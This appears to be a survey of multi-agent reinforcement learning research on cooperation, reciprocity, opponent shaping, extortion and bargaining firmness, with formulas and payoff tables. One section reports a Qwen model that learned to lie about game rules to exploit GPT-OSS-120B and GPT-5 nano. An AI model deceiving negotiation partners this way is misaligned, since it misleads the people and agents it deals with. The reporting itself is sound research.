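In a real game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and works out what the partner gains from each move that departs from it. This gain is the *debit*:

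D = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, a*)

Here *s* is the state of the game, *a* is the partner's actual move and *a\** is the move the cooperative policy would have made. Q₂ is what the partner can expect to earn if both sides cooperate from then on. The agent estimates the debit by simulating many games that continue from each of the two moves and comparing the partner's average scores.

Once the debits add up to more than a threshold T, the agent switches to the safe policy for *k* turns, then resets the total to zero and cooperates again. It chooses *k* so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained by defecting, where α is greater than 1. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a partner that defects once gains 1, then loses 1 in each round of mutual defection. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so the agent defects for two. The partner gets 3 + 1 + 1 =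 5 over the three rounds, instead of the 6 it would have got by cooperating.

A higher threshold makes the agent less likely to punish a partner because of an error in its own estimates, but it also lets the partner cheat a little without being punished. A higher α deters cheating more strongly but makes mistaken punishments more harmful.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner who knows exactly how the agent works still does best by cooperating, provided that in every state

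V₂(cooperation) − V₂(safe play) > d*/δ

V₂ is the partner's expected total, d* is the most the partner can gain from a single deviation, and δ is the factor by which it discounts each later turn. The proof also assumes that the safe policy is the partner's best reply during a punishment and that the agent has learned its policies and values exactly, though trained networks only approximate them.

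The method also assumes that all cooperative policies divide the gains in the same way, and this assumption matters more for bargaining. A 95–5 split has the same total as a 50–50 split, so training on the sum of the scores does not favor either. The designer has to decide what a fair split is before the agent can count a lowball offer as a debit.

### Tests in Coins and Pong

The table gives the average score of the agent on the left with each partner in Coins.

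| Agent | Cooperative partner | Selfish partner | amTFT partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Selfish | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A selfish agent earns 32 against amTFT, about half of what it would have earned by cooperating, but only 2 against another selfish agent. It still profits from amTFT's attempts to return to cooperation because it can cheat again after each punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α every time amTFT punishes. Tang and colleagues' agents do the reverse, punishing a persistent defector less and less often.

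Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried an agent that permanently switches to selfish play as soon as its partner makes an unexpected move. It earned only 2 in self-play, no better than a selfish agent, because it treated harmless variation as defection. With amTFT, a partner builds up no debit by reaching the same result through different moves.

Their second game was a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so both do best if nobody scores. Cooperative agents learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. In self-play, amTFT lost 2 points on average, while cooperative agents lost 1 and selfish agents lost 7. Against a selfish partner, amTFT lost far less than the cooperative agent did.

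A selfish partner trained in self-play is only one possible exploiter, so the researchers also froze each agent in Coins and trained a new learner against it. The learner came to exploit the cooperative agent but cooperated with amTFT, and the learner and amTFT both earned more than two selfish agents would have.

### Doing without the partner's score

An amTFT agent has to know its partner's payoffs to calculate a debit. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement for two-player games. Its agent predicts how the partner will respond to a move, then estimates the partner's payoff by valuing the outcome as if the two had swapped places. It adds this estimate to its own expected payoff to learn a cooperative policy and subtracts it to learn a hostile one.

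The agent tracks its own losses rather than its partner's gains. It adds up how much worse off the partner's moves leave it than a cooperative partner's would have, and when the total passes a threshold, it plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps.

Morri and colleagues tested this against PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points. An agent with only the cooperative policy scored 0.7 a round, while PPO scored 3.7. When the agent could switch policies, the two sides together scored 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. Switching worked even when the agent started untrained and learned both policies while playing.

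Because the punishment has a fixed length, a partner with enough to gain from cheating could still benefit overall. Punishment can also hurt the punisher. In a small version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, the switching agent often punished its PPO partner by zapping it, which also stopped the partner from cleaning. The pair earned 16 in total, compared with 18 when the agent always cooperated and 14 for two PPO learners, though results varied too much between runs to be sure of that order.

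### Shaping a partner that learns

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as part of a fixed environment. *Opponent shaping* takes into account that the partner is learning too, and chooses moves that influence what it learns. The first such method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), from 2018. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters and V₁ is the first player's expected payoff, ordinary learning tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while LOLA tries to increase

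V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change the partner is about to make in response. LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners usually end up defecting.

Shaping can also be used to exploit other learners. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a learning rule called DUOS to earn as much as possible over a long series of matches. By the end of a series against a simple learner, the learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can also steer other learners, towards coordination in some games and towards being exploited in others.

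### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much cheaper way to shape a partner. Standard training makes a move more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which is how much better it turned out than the agent's average from the same position. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round *t*, A₁(t), with

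A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in the current round, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term.

The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far. Training reinforces moves that help the partner if it has gone well, and moves that hurt the partner if it has gone badly. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent lost 2 in the only earlier round. It now makes a move that loses 1 for itself and 3 for the partner. The added term is 0.9 × 0.9 × (−2) × (−3) = 4.86, so the move counts as +3.86 and becomes more likely, even though the agent loses by it. If the agent had gained 2 in the earlier round, the same move would count as −5.86.

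Duque and colleagues prove that earlier shaping methods implicitly do the same thing. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two players that adds one such term for each other player.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They first showed that standard reinforcement learning in self-play made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games tested, even when the models had started out fairly cooperative.

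Two additions made Advantage Alignment workable at this scale. The researchers ran groups of games from the same random starting conditions and judged each game against the others in its group, so that a lucky start would not be mistaken for skill. They also had the model play about half its games against older versions of itself. Training requires access to the partner's advantages, but the finished agent sees only what an ordinary player would.

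### Trust-and-Split

In their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If the claims total more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their claims. The hands and claims become public before the next round.

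Players earn the most together if they tell the truth and give all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand. That earns each player 50 a round on average. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5.

The researchers trained the fixed cooperators and defectors because they would have been hard to write by hand for a game with free conversation. The cooperators learned to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, and the defectors learned to maximise their own. The table shows average payoffs per round.

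| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Defector and defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperator scores 32.4 less against the defector than in self-play, yet the defector earns only 0.7 more than it would have by cooperating. This difference comes from the rules. With the winning hand, a greedy player and an honest one both claim all ten coins. With the losing hand, the greedy player still claims all ten and ends up with five coins worth 1 each, while its partner loses five coins worth 10 each. A test that reported only the defector's gain would have made the cooperators look almost impossible to exploit.

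A partner scores much higher against the Advantage Alignment agent by playing as the agent does (41.6) than by defecting (30.0). Against a defector, however, the agent scores slightly less than the 27.5 it could have got by defecting too.

The researchers acknowledge that the agent also exploited cooperators. Doing so lowered its own score, since it got 44.9 with a cooperator and another cooperator would have got 49.9. In the second game, where players divide several kinds of item and can see each other's values but not talk, exploiting cooperators raised the agent's score. It averaged 134 with an unconditional cooperator, which got 102.7, while full cooperation would have given each of them about 128. Against a partner that always demanded everything, the agent averaged 82.0 to the partner's 86.5, while an unconditional cooperator got 68.3 to the partner's 141.7.

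The self-play average of 41.6 combines two kinds of outcome. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play and scored about 27.5 a round, so the other six must have averaged about 46. A developer who trained only one agent would have a one-in-four chance of getting a greedy one, and would need to test it before relying on it.

When the researchers removed the added term from the formula by setting β to zero and kept everything else the same, every run turned greedy. Too large a β also caused problems, because the added term is positive when both advantages are negative, so agents could increase it by doing badly themselves. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the two splitting games.

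The method has not yet transferred to another model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B with the settings they had used for Qwen, and in all three runs its output became malformed after about 400 training steps. Settings tuned for Olmo might have worked better. All of the games have two players, and the researchers offer no guarantee of performance against the worst possible partner.

### A small model that learned to exploit a larger one

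Piche and colleagues also froze several agents and trained a new Qwen model to exploit each one. In Trust-and-Split, the Qwen model did badly at first against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that they ran at its low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, it began to win more at the larger model's expense, and the gap kept growing.

One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would say that scissors beats rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in the published example it reasoned about the arithmetic but didn't question the claim. The same lie worked on GPT-5 nano in a single training run, where the exploitation began after about 150 steps.

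GPT-OSS-120B had also done worst against the prompts that Wang and colleagues found by search, some of which misstated the rules too. So two quite different searches found the same kind of weakness. Neither shows how a current frontier model would do, or how GPT-OSS-120B would do with more time to reason.

A learner trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents ended up cooperating with them, on average over eight runs. The learner could have missed a way to exploit them, but this is less likely because the same training method had found a way to exploit GPT-OSS-120B.

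The rules of Trust-and-Split also limit what a learner can gain. Even a player that received all ten coins in every round would average only 55, compared with 50 from full cooperation. In the 100-unit ultimatum game, a best responder could gain 49 over an even split. An agent that deters a partner from seeking a 10% gain might not deter one that could nearly double its payoff.

The agent's firmness also depends on seeing the hands and claims after each round, which lets it identify and punish liars. In many real negotiations, a buyer never learns the seller's costs, so an agent that has learned to retaliate after a betrayal might not notice one.

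### Extortion

Retaliation works by making cooperation the partner's best reply. A partner can use the same principle to demand more than its share. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an *extortion* strategy rewards the other player's cooperation just enough to make giving in worthwhile.

Suppose an extortioner always defects after its partner defects, but cooperates only 80% of the time after its partner cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier and no known last round, a partner averages 1 a round in the long run if it always defects and 1.6, the most it can get, if it always cooperates. A partner looking for its best response will therefore always cooperate, and the extortioner will average 2.2. Two copies of the extortioner do badly together, because once both have defected in the same round, neither ever cooperates again.

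Theorists described a family of such strategies in 2012. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents trained with M-FOS, a 2022 shaping method, discovered them without help.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied how extortion can lead to cooperation. Their agents were small networks that remember the whole game and can adapt to a partner *in context*, meaning during play and without any change to their weights. They played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, in which mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection pays nothing. The researchers went through three steps:

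1. They trained an agent against thousands of simple random strategies. It learned to work out what kind of partner it had within a game and to switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt. With a standard training algorithm called A2C, the extortioner averaged about 1.25 a round, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation.
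3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating, so both gradually learned to cooperate more.

Unlike the pair of fixed extortioners above, the agents in the last step could learn. In the 80% example, a player who cooperates gives up 1 now and gains 1.6 on average in the next round, so a learner facing an extortioner has a reason to cooperate more often. When both agents learn this, they lead each other out of mutual defection.

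The researchers then combined the steps. Agents played half their games against each other and half against random strategies, without knowing which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told the agents who their partner was, or removed the random strategies, the agents defected. The agents seem to have needed a reason to learn to tell their partners apart.

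With A2C, some pairs of extortioners that had started to cooperate later went back to defecting. The agents in the mixed pool defected heavily against simple partners that did not retaliate.

The first two steps suggest a risk for language-model agents, which also adapt during a conversation. An agent that always looks for the best response to its current partner treats that partner's terms as fixed, so it gives in even when it could get the partner to offer more. The final cooperative agents still adapt in this way. Freezing them and training a new extortioner against them would show whether they had learned to resist extortion as well as to cooperate.

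### Whether resistance carries over to new exploiters

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) tested agents trained with POLA, an improved version of LOLA, in a small version of Coins. The agents resisted exploitation by a partner that took every coin, averaging −0.03 against it, compared with −0.31 for an unconditional cooperator. But a tree-search exploiter, which simulates many continuations of the game before each move, earned more by cheating the POLA agents than it could have by cooperating fully.

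POLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, so a partner that optimises for longer can exploit it. Aghajohari and colleagues instead trained an agent against a "detective", a network that receives information about how the agent would behave and approximates the best response. The agent's training accounts for how the detective would respond to changes in the agent's policy. The resulting agent did worse than POLA against the constant defector, scoring −0.11, but the tree-search exploiter cooperated with it fully. Ranking the two agents by their scores against the constant defector would therefore have put POLA first, even though it was more exploitable.

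The agent had trained against the detective but not the tree search, so in this case its resistance carried over to a new opponent. It also needed some self-play during training, because agents trained without it learned policies that resembled extortion and did not cooperate with their own copies.

Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit in repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game. They trained exploiters against DUOS in six rounds and added each new exploiter to DUOS's training partners. DUOS's exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144. Two other shaping methods that specialise in exploiting learners also gained less against DUOS, although it had not trained with them.

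The Advantage Alignment agents are a partial success. They trained only with current and older versions of themselves, yet held up fairly well against defectors and learners they had never met. However, the exploiters in the splitting games were either simple scripts or Qwen models trained with standard reinforcement learning, so they may have shared blind spots with the agents. The method is also hard to reproduce. When Lee and colleagues ran the original small-network version with its authors' settings, it failed their checks, so they left it out of their tournament.

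A trained reciprocator could still lose to a new kind of exploiter, as KataGo did. Nobody seems to have run a prompt search against an Advantage Alignment agent, though it would take much less compute than training each agent for Trust-and-Split, which took 48 hours on a high-end processor. The search could include partners that tell lies the agent had never met, or that cooperate for nine rounds and cheat in the last.

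## What it costs to refuse low offers

Refusing a low offer costs an agent whatever it would have received, so firmness pays only if enough partners offer more because of it. In the 100-unit game, agent P accepts any positive offer and agent F refuses anything below 40. Suppose a share *q* of their partners are stubborn and always offer 5, while the rest are best responders that offer the least the agent will accept. The average payoffs are

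P: 5q + (1 − q)

F: 40(1 − q)

F does better than P as long as the share of stubborn partners, q, is below 39/44, or about 89%. If half the partners are stubborn, F averages 20 and P averages 3. If 95% are stubborn, F averages 2 and P averages 4.8.

The threshold is lower when the stubborn partners offer more. If they offer 30 instead of 5, F does better only while q is below 57%, because it now gives up 30 each time it refuses one of them.

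F's refusals also hurt its partners. When half of them are stubborn, F earns 17 more per game than P, but the two sides together earn an average of 50 instead of 100. Refusing low offers can therefore be the right policy for the agent's owner even though it reduces the two sides' combined earnings.

The calculation assumes that best responders know the agent's minimum, which a stranger in a one-off game usually doesn't. As *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* (2015) points out, a refusal can encourage higher offers only if the two sides are likely to meet again. Suppose there is one more round, and refusing 5 now raises the next offer from 5 to 40 with probability *r*. If the agent accepts any offer in the last round, refusing now earns it 5 + 35*r* on average and accepting twice earns it 10, so refusing is better if *r* is above 1/7.

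### Firm agents that disagree about fairness

Two firm agents can also end up with nothing even when neither is trying to exploit the other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If their choices differ, both get zero.

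An agent that wants the highest total will choose B, since 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2, while one that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will choose S. Each gets an efficient result when paired with a copy of itself, but when paired with each other they get zero in every round. A fair coin toss between B and S would give them 3 and 1.5 on average, and is also a principled choice because it maximises the product of their average payoffs.

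The researchers tested this in a version of Coins with two kinds of coin. Players can collect the first kind only by moving onto it together, and always collecting these coins gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Each coin of the second kind belongs to a single player, so letting the disadvantaged player take some of these makes the payoffs more equal. The agents used a version of amTFT, the method that counts a partner's gains from cheating. With this version, they can aim for either the highest total payoff or a more equal result.

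A score of 0 meant that cooperation had failed completely, and 1 was the best possible result by either standard. Pairs that both aimed for the highest total scored 0.82, and pairs that both aimed for equality scored 0.95. When the first player aimed for the total and the second for equality, the score fell to 0.12. Agents sometimes mistook their partner's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. With the roles reversed, the score was 0.92, perhaps because each player's standard then favoured the other player.

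Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept both standards. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is following the other standard, and if so may switch to it. It punishes only behaviour that fits neither. Making the first player flexible in this way raised the worst pairing's score from 0.12 to 0.91, and making the second player flexible raised it to 0.69.

But a partner can take advantage of this flexibility by insisting on the standard it prefers. In the game with B and S, a flexible first player gets 2 instead of 4 whenever the second player insists on S. Stastny and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If two standards each lead to an equilibrium and a mismatched pair does worse than either, no player in that pair can earn more than the lower of its two equilibrium payoffs. A policy that beats this limit with both kinds of partner is not an equilibrium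 policy, so someone can exploit it.

The loss is limited, though, if the agent is flexible only about reasonable outcomes. The researchers give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). No standard that treats the players alike would favour the second, so an agent can refuse it without being unreasonable. This test is less useful when the players are dividing 100 units, because every split has the same total and an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to object to 95–5.

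### How people respond to low offers

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money, and responders rejected 16% of offers, giving up what they had been offered. Rejections were less common when the responder's share was larger and when there was more money to divide.

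There are two main explanations for why people refuse low offers. One is that people have *social preferences*, meaning they care about what others receive as well as what they get themselves. They may want to punish unfair behaviour or prefer equal outcomes. The other is that anger overrides self-interest. This anger could still be useful in the long run, because people known to react angrily may get better offers.

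*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) tested these explanations by changing what a refusal does. Proposers could offer either an even split or 80:20 in their own favour. In the usual game, a refusal left both players with nothing. In the second version, the proposer still kept their share. Responders rejected 33.3% of the 80:20 offers in the usual game but only 6.5% in the second version, even though they reported more anger in the second version.

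This result favours social preferences, since anger alone should have led people to refuse in both versions. Responders also weren't trying to get better offers later, because the matches were anonymous and proposers learned only their total score after all 48 games. But some earlier experiments found similar rejection rates in both versions, so the debate isn't settled.

People also consider what else the proposer could have offered. In experiments described in *Fairness overrides reputation*, proposers chose between keeping 8 of 10 units and one alternative. Responders rejected the 8–2 split most often when the alternative was 5–5. A test that gives an agent a low offer without the alternatives omits information that people use to judge such offers.

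The human results also suggest that responders can discourage low offers at less cost by refusing only some of them. If responders refuse a third of 80:20 offers, a proposer who makes them gets about 53 on average, barely more than the 50 from an even split. If responders refused more than 37.5% of them, the even split would be more profitable.

F could do something similar by accepting 60% of positive offers below 40, chosen at random. A partner that offered 1 would keep 59.4 on average, slightly less than the 60 it would keep by offering 40. F would still get 40 from best responders and would now average 3 from the stubborn partners. It would do better than P until about 95% of partners were stubborn, up from 89%. But partners would need many games to learn the refusal rate.

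People seem willing to let software refuse offers for them. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people consider it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so.

### Exploiting weak opponents safely

An agent would take the 5 if it knew its partner was stubborn and hold out if it knew its partner was a best responder. Acting on a guess about the partner can lead to large losses, which poker researchers have measured.

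*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the *restricted Nash response*. Given a model of how the opponent plays, the player finds an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play as well as possible. This opponent resembles the mixture of stubborn partners and best responders in the 100-unit game. At *p* = 0 the method gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 a best response to the model. For values in between, no other strategy earns more against the model without being more exploitable.

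The researchers tested strategies designed to beat a weak poker program called A60. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player that folds every hand would lose 750.

| Strategy | Winnings against A60 | Worst result against eight programs |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 0 |
| Restricted Nash response | 582 | −45 |
| Approximate best response | 2,170 | −701 |

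The restricted response won six times as much from A60 as the equilibrium strategy did, and its worst loss was small. The best response won far more from A60 but lost nearly as much to another program as a player that always folds would lose.

Work on *safe opponent exploitation* sets a stricter limit. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average.

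*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent whose user sets a budget for how much it may risk. Before using a new strategy, the agent calculates how much a best responder would win against it and rejects the strategy if that amount is over budget. One test opponent played badly at first to invite exploitation, then switched to a best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand to this opponent, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

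A cautious agent loses some profit because it has to collect evidence before it starts exploiting an opponent. Li and Huang's agent faced 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread across many decisions. It began to exploit only one of them within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. A negotiation with ten offers would give it very little evidence.

These experiments all used zero-sum games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a way to extend the restricted response to games with shared gains or more than two players. But in bargaining, an agent may be able to guarantee itself only zero, so the developer would also need to limit how much a best-responding partner could take.

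### Finding out why an agent accepted

An agent that accepts 5 units may have given in to pressure, been generous on purpose, followed an instruction to close a deal, or miscalculated. A developer would handle each case differently and might not want to change the generosity at all.

Varying what an agent gets if it refuses (its outside option) shows whether it adjusts the minimum offer it will accept. If refusing guarantees 40 instead of nothing, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should raise its minimum to about 40. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes such a test of 12 language models. Only one set its minimum at the right level for the outside option. Two moved theirs in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction.

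Three of the 12 models had no minimum. One of these accepted every offer, and took 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. A fourth model had no clear minimum until the payoffs changed, then adopted the typical human minimum instead of the one that would have earned it the most points. If a model's minimum stays at the human value no matter how many points it gets for refusing, the paper treats that minimum as a memorised boundary. A model that appears firm can therefore be as unresponsive to the payoffs as one that appears weak, and an average rejection rate would not reveal the problem in either case.

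The model that took 10 instead of 40 could have been generous or ignored the numbers. The second game used by Buskens and colleagues suggests a way to tell which. If the partner keeps its share whatever the agent decides, accepting 10 no longer helps the partner, so a generous agent should take the 40. An agent that accepts everything would still take the 10.

Testers can also state the goal and change it between runs. An agent told to maximise the joint total should accept 5, because refusing would destroy 100 units. An agent told that only its own payoff counts should refuse if it has a better outside option. If it still accepts, generosity is an unlikely explanation. Running the test with and without an instruction to reach agreement would show whether that instruction causes the agent to accept. Testers could also add a strict price limit like the one in TERMS-Bench, where models almost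 never made impossible deals.

To check for poor arithmetic, the tester can ask the agent to calculate its payoffs from accepting and from refusing before it decides. If the agent correctly calculates that accepting would leave it worse off than refusing and accepts anyway, arithmetic isn't the problem. The question might make the agent more careful, so the tester should compare the results with games played without it.

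Repeated games provide another check. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should accept an offer of 5 in a single anonymous game with no outside option, but may refuse it early in a long series to get better offers later. It might also accept a low first offer to build a relationship, but should stop if the offers don't improve. An agent that accepts in every round, even when refusals would bring higher offers, is pliable or generous. The tests that change the goal and the partner's payoff can help show which.

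### Does selecting for firmness cause conflict?

Suppose a developer creates many versions of F with different minimums and keeps whichever earns the most against best responders. A minimum of 40 earns 40, and a minimum of 99 earns 99. The developer would end up with an agent that refuses an offer of 98% of the money, and two such agents would never agree on a split.

Agents selected in this way might also provoke conflicts. The agents in the two-coin game punished partners that followed a different idea of fairness, and a stricter agent would probably do this more often. If the partner treats the punishment as an attack and retaliates, the two could remain in conflict even though both were willing to cooperate.

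Giving in can also lead to conflict, because it lets aggressors gain, as the attackers did in Welfare Diplomacy. If no one in a population retaliates, agents have a reason to become aggressive.

Some evidence also suggests that agents can resist exploitation and still cooperate. In the comparison by Smithline and colleagues, the two models with the lowest exploitability also had the best balance between total payoff and fairness. Advantage Alignment agents earned much more with copies of themselves than a defector could earn against them. But neither study selected agents purely for low exploitability, so they don't rule out that doing so could reduce cooperation.

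The usual reply is to score resistance together with agreement with willing partners, but the result depends on how the tester combines the two. Suppose half the test partners are best responders and the other half are willing partners that offer 40, 45 or 50 with equal probability.

| Agent's minimum | Average from willing partners | From best responders | Overall average | Willing offers accepted |
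|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1 | 23 | 100% |
| 40 | 45 | 40 | 42.5 | 100% |
| 50 | 16.7 | 50 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 99 | 0 | 99 | 49.5 | 0% |

The agent with a minimum of 99 ranks first on the overall average, although it refuses every willing partner. The tester could instead require agents to accept, say, 95% of offers from willing partners, then rank those that pass by their results against best responders. The agent with a minimum of 40 would then rank first.

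The result still depends on which partners the testers count as willing. If all the willing partners offered 50, an agent with a minimum of 50 would pass and win, but it would then refuse a partner that sincerely thought 45 was fair. If partners offering 5 also counted as willing, the winning agent would have a minimum of 5. Testers therefore need to include partners with different reasonable ideas of fairness and say which offers they consider too low to be reasonable.
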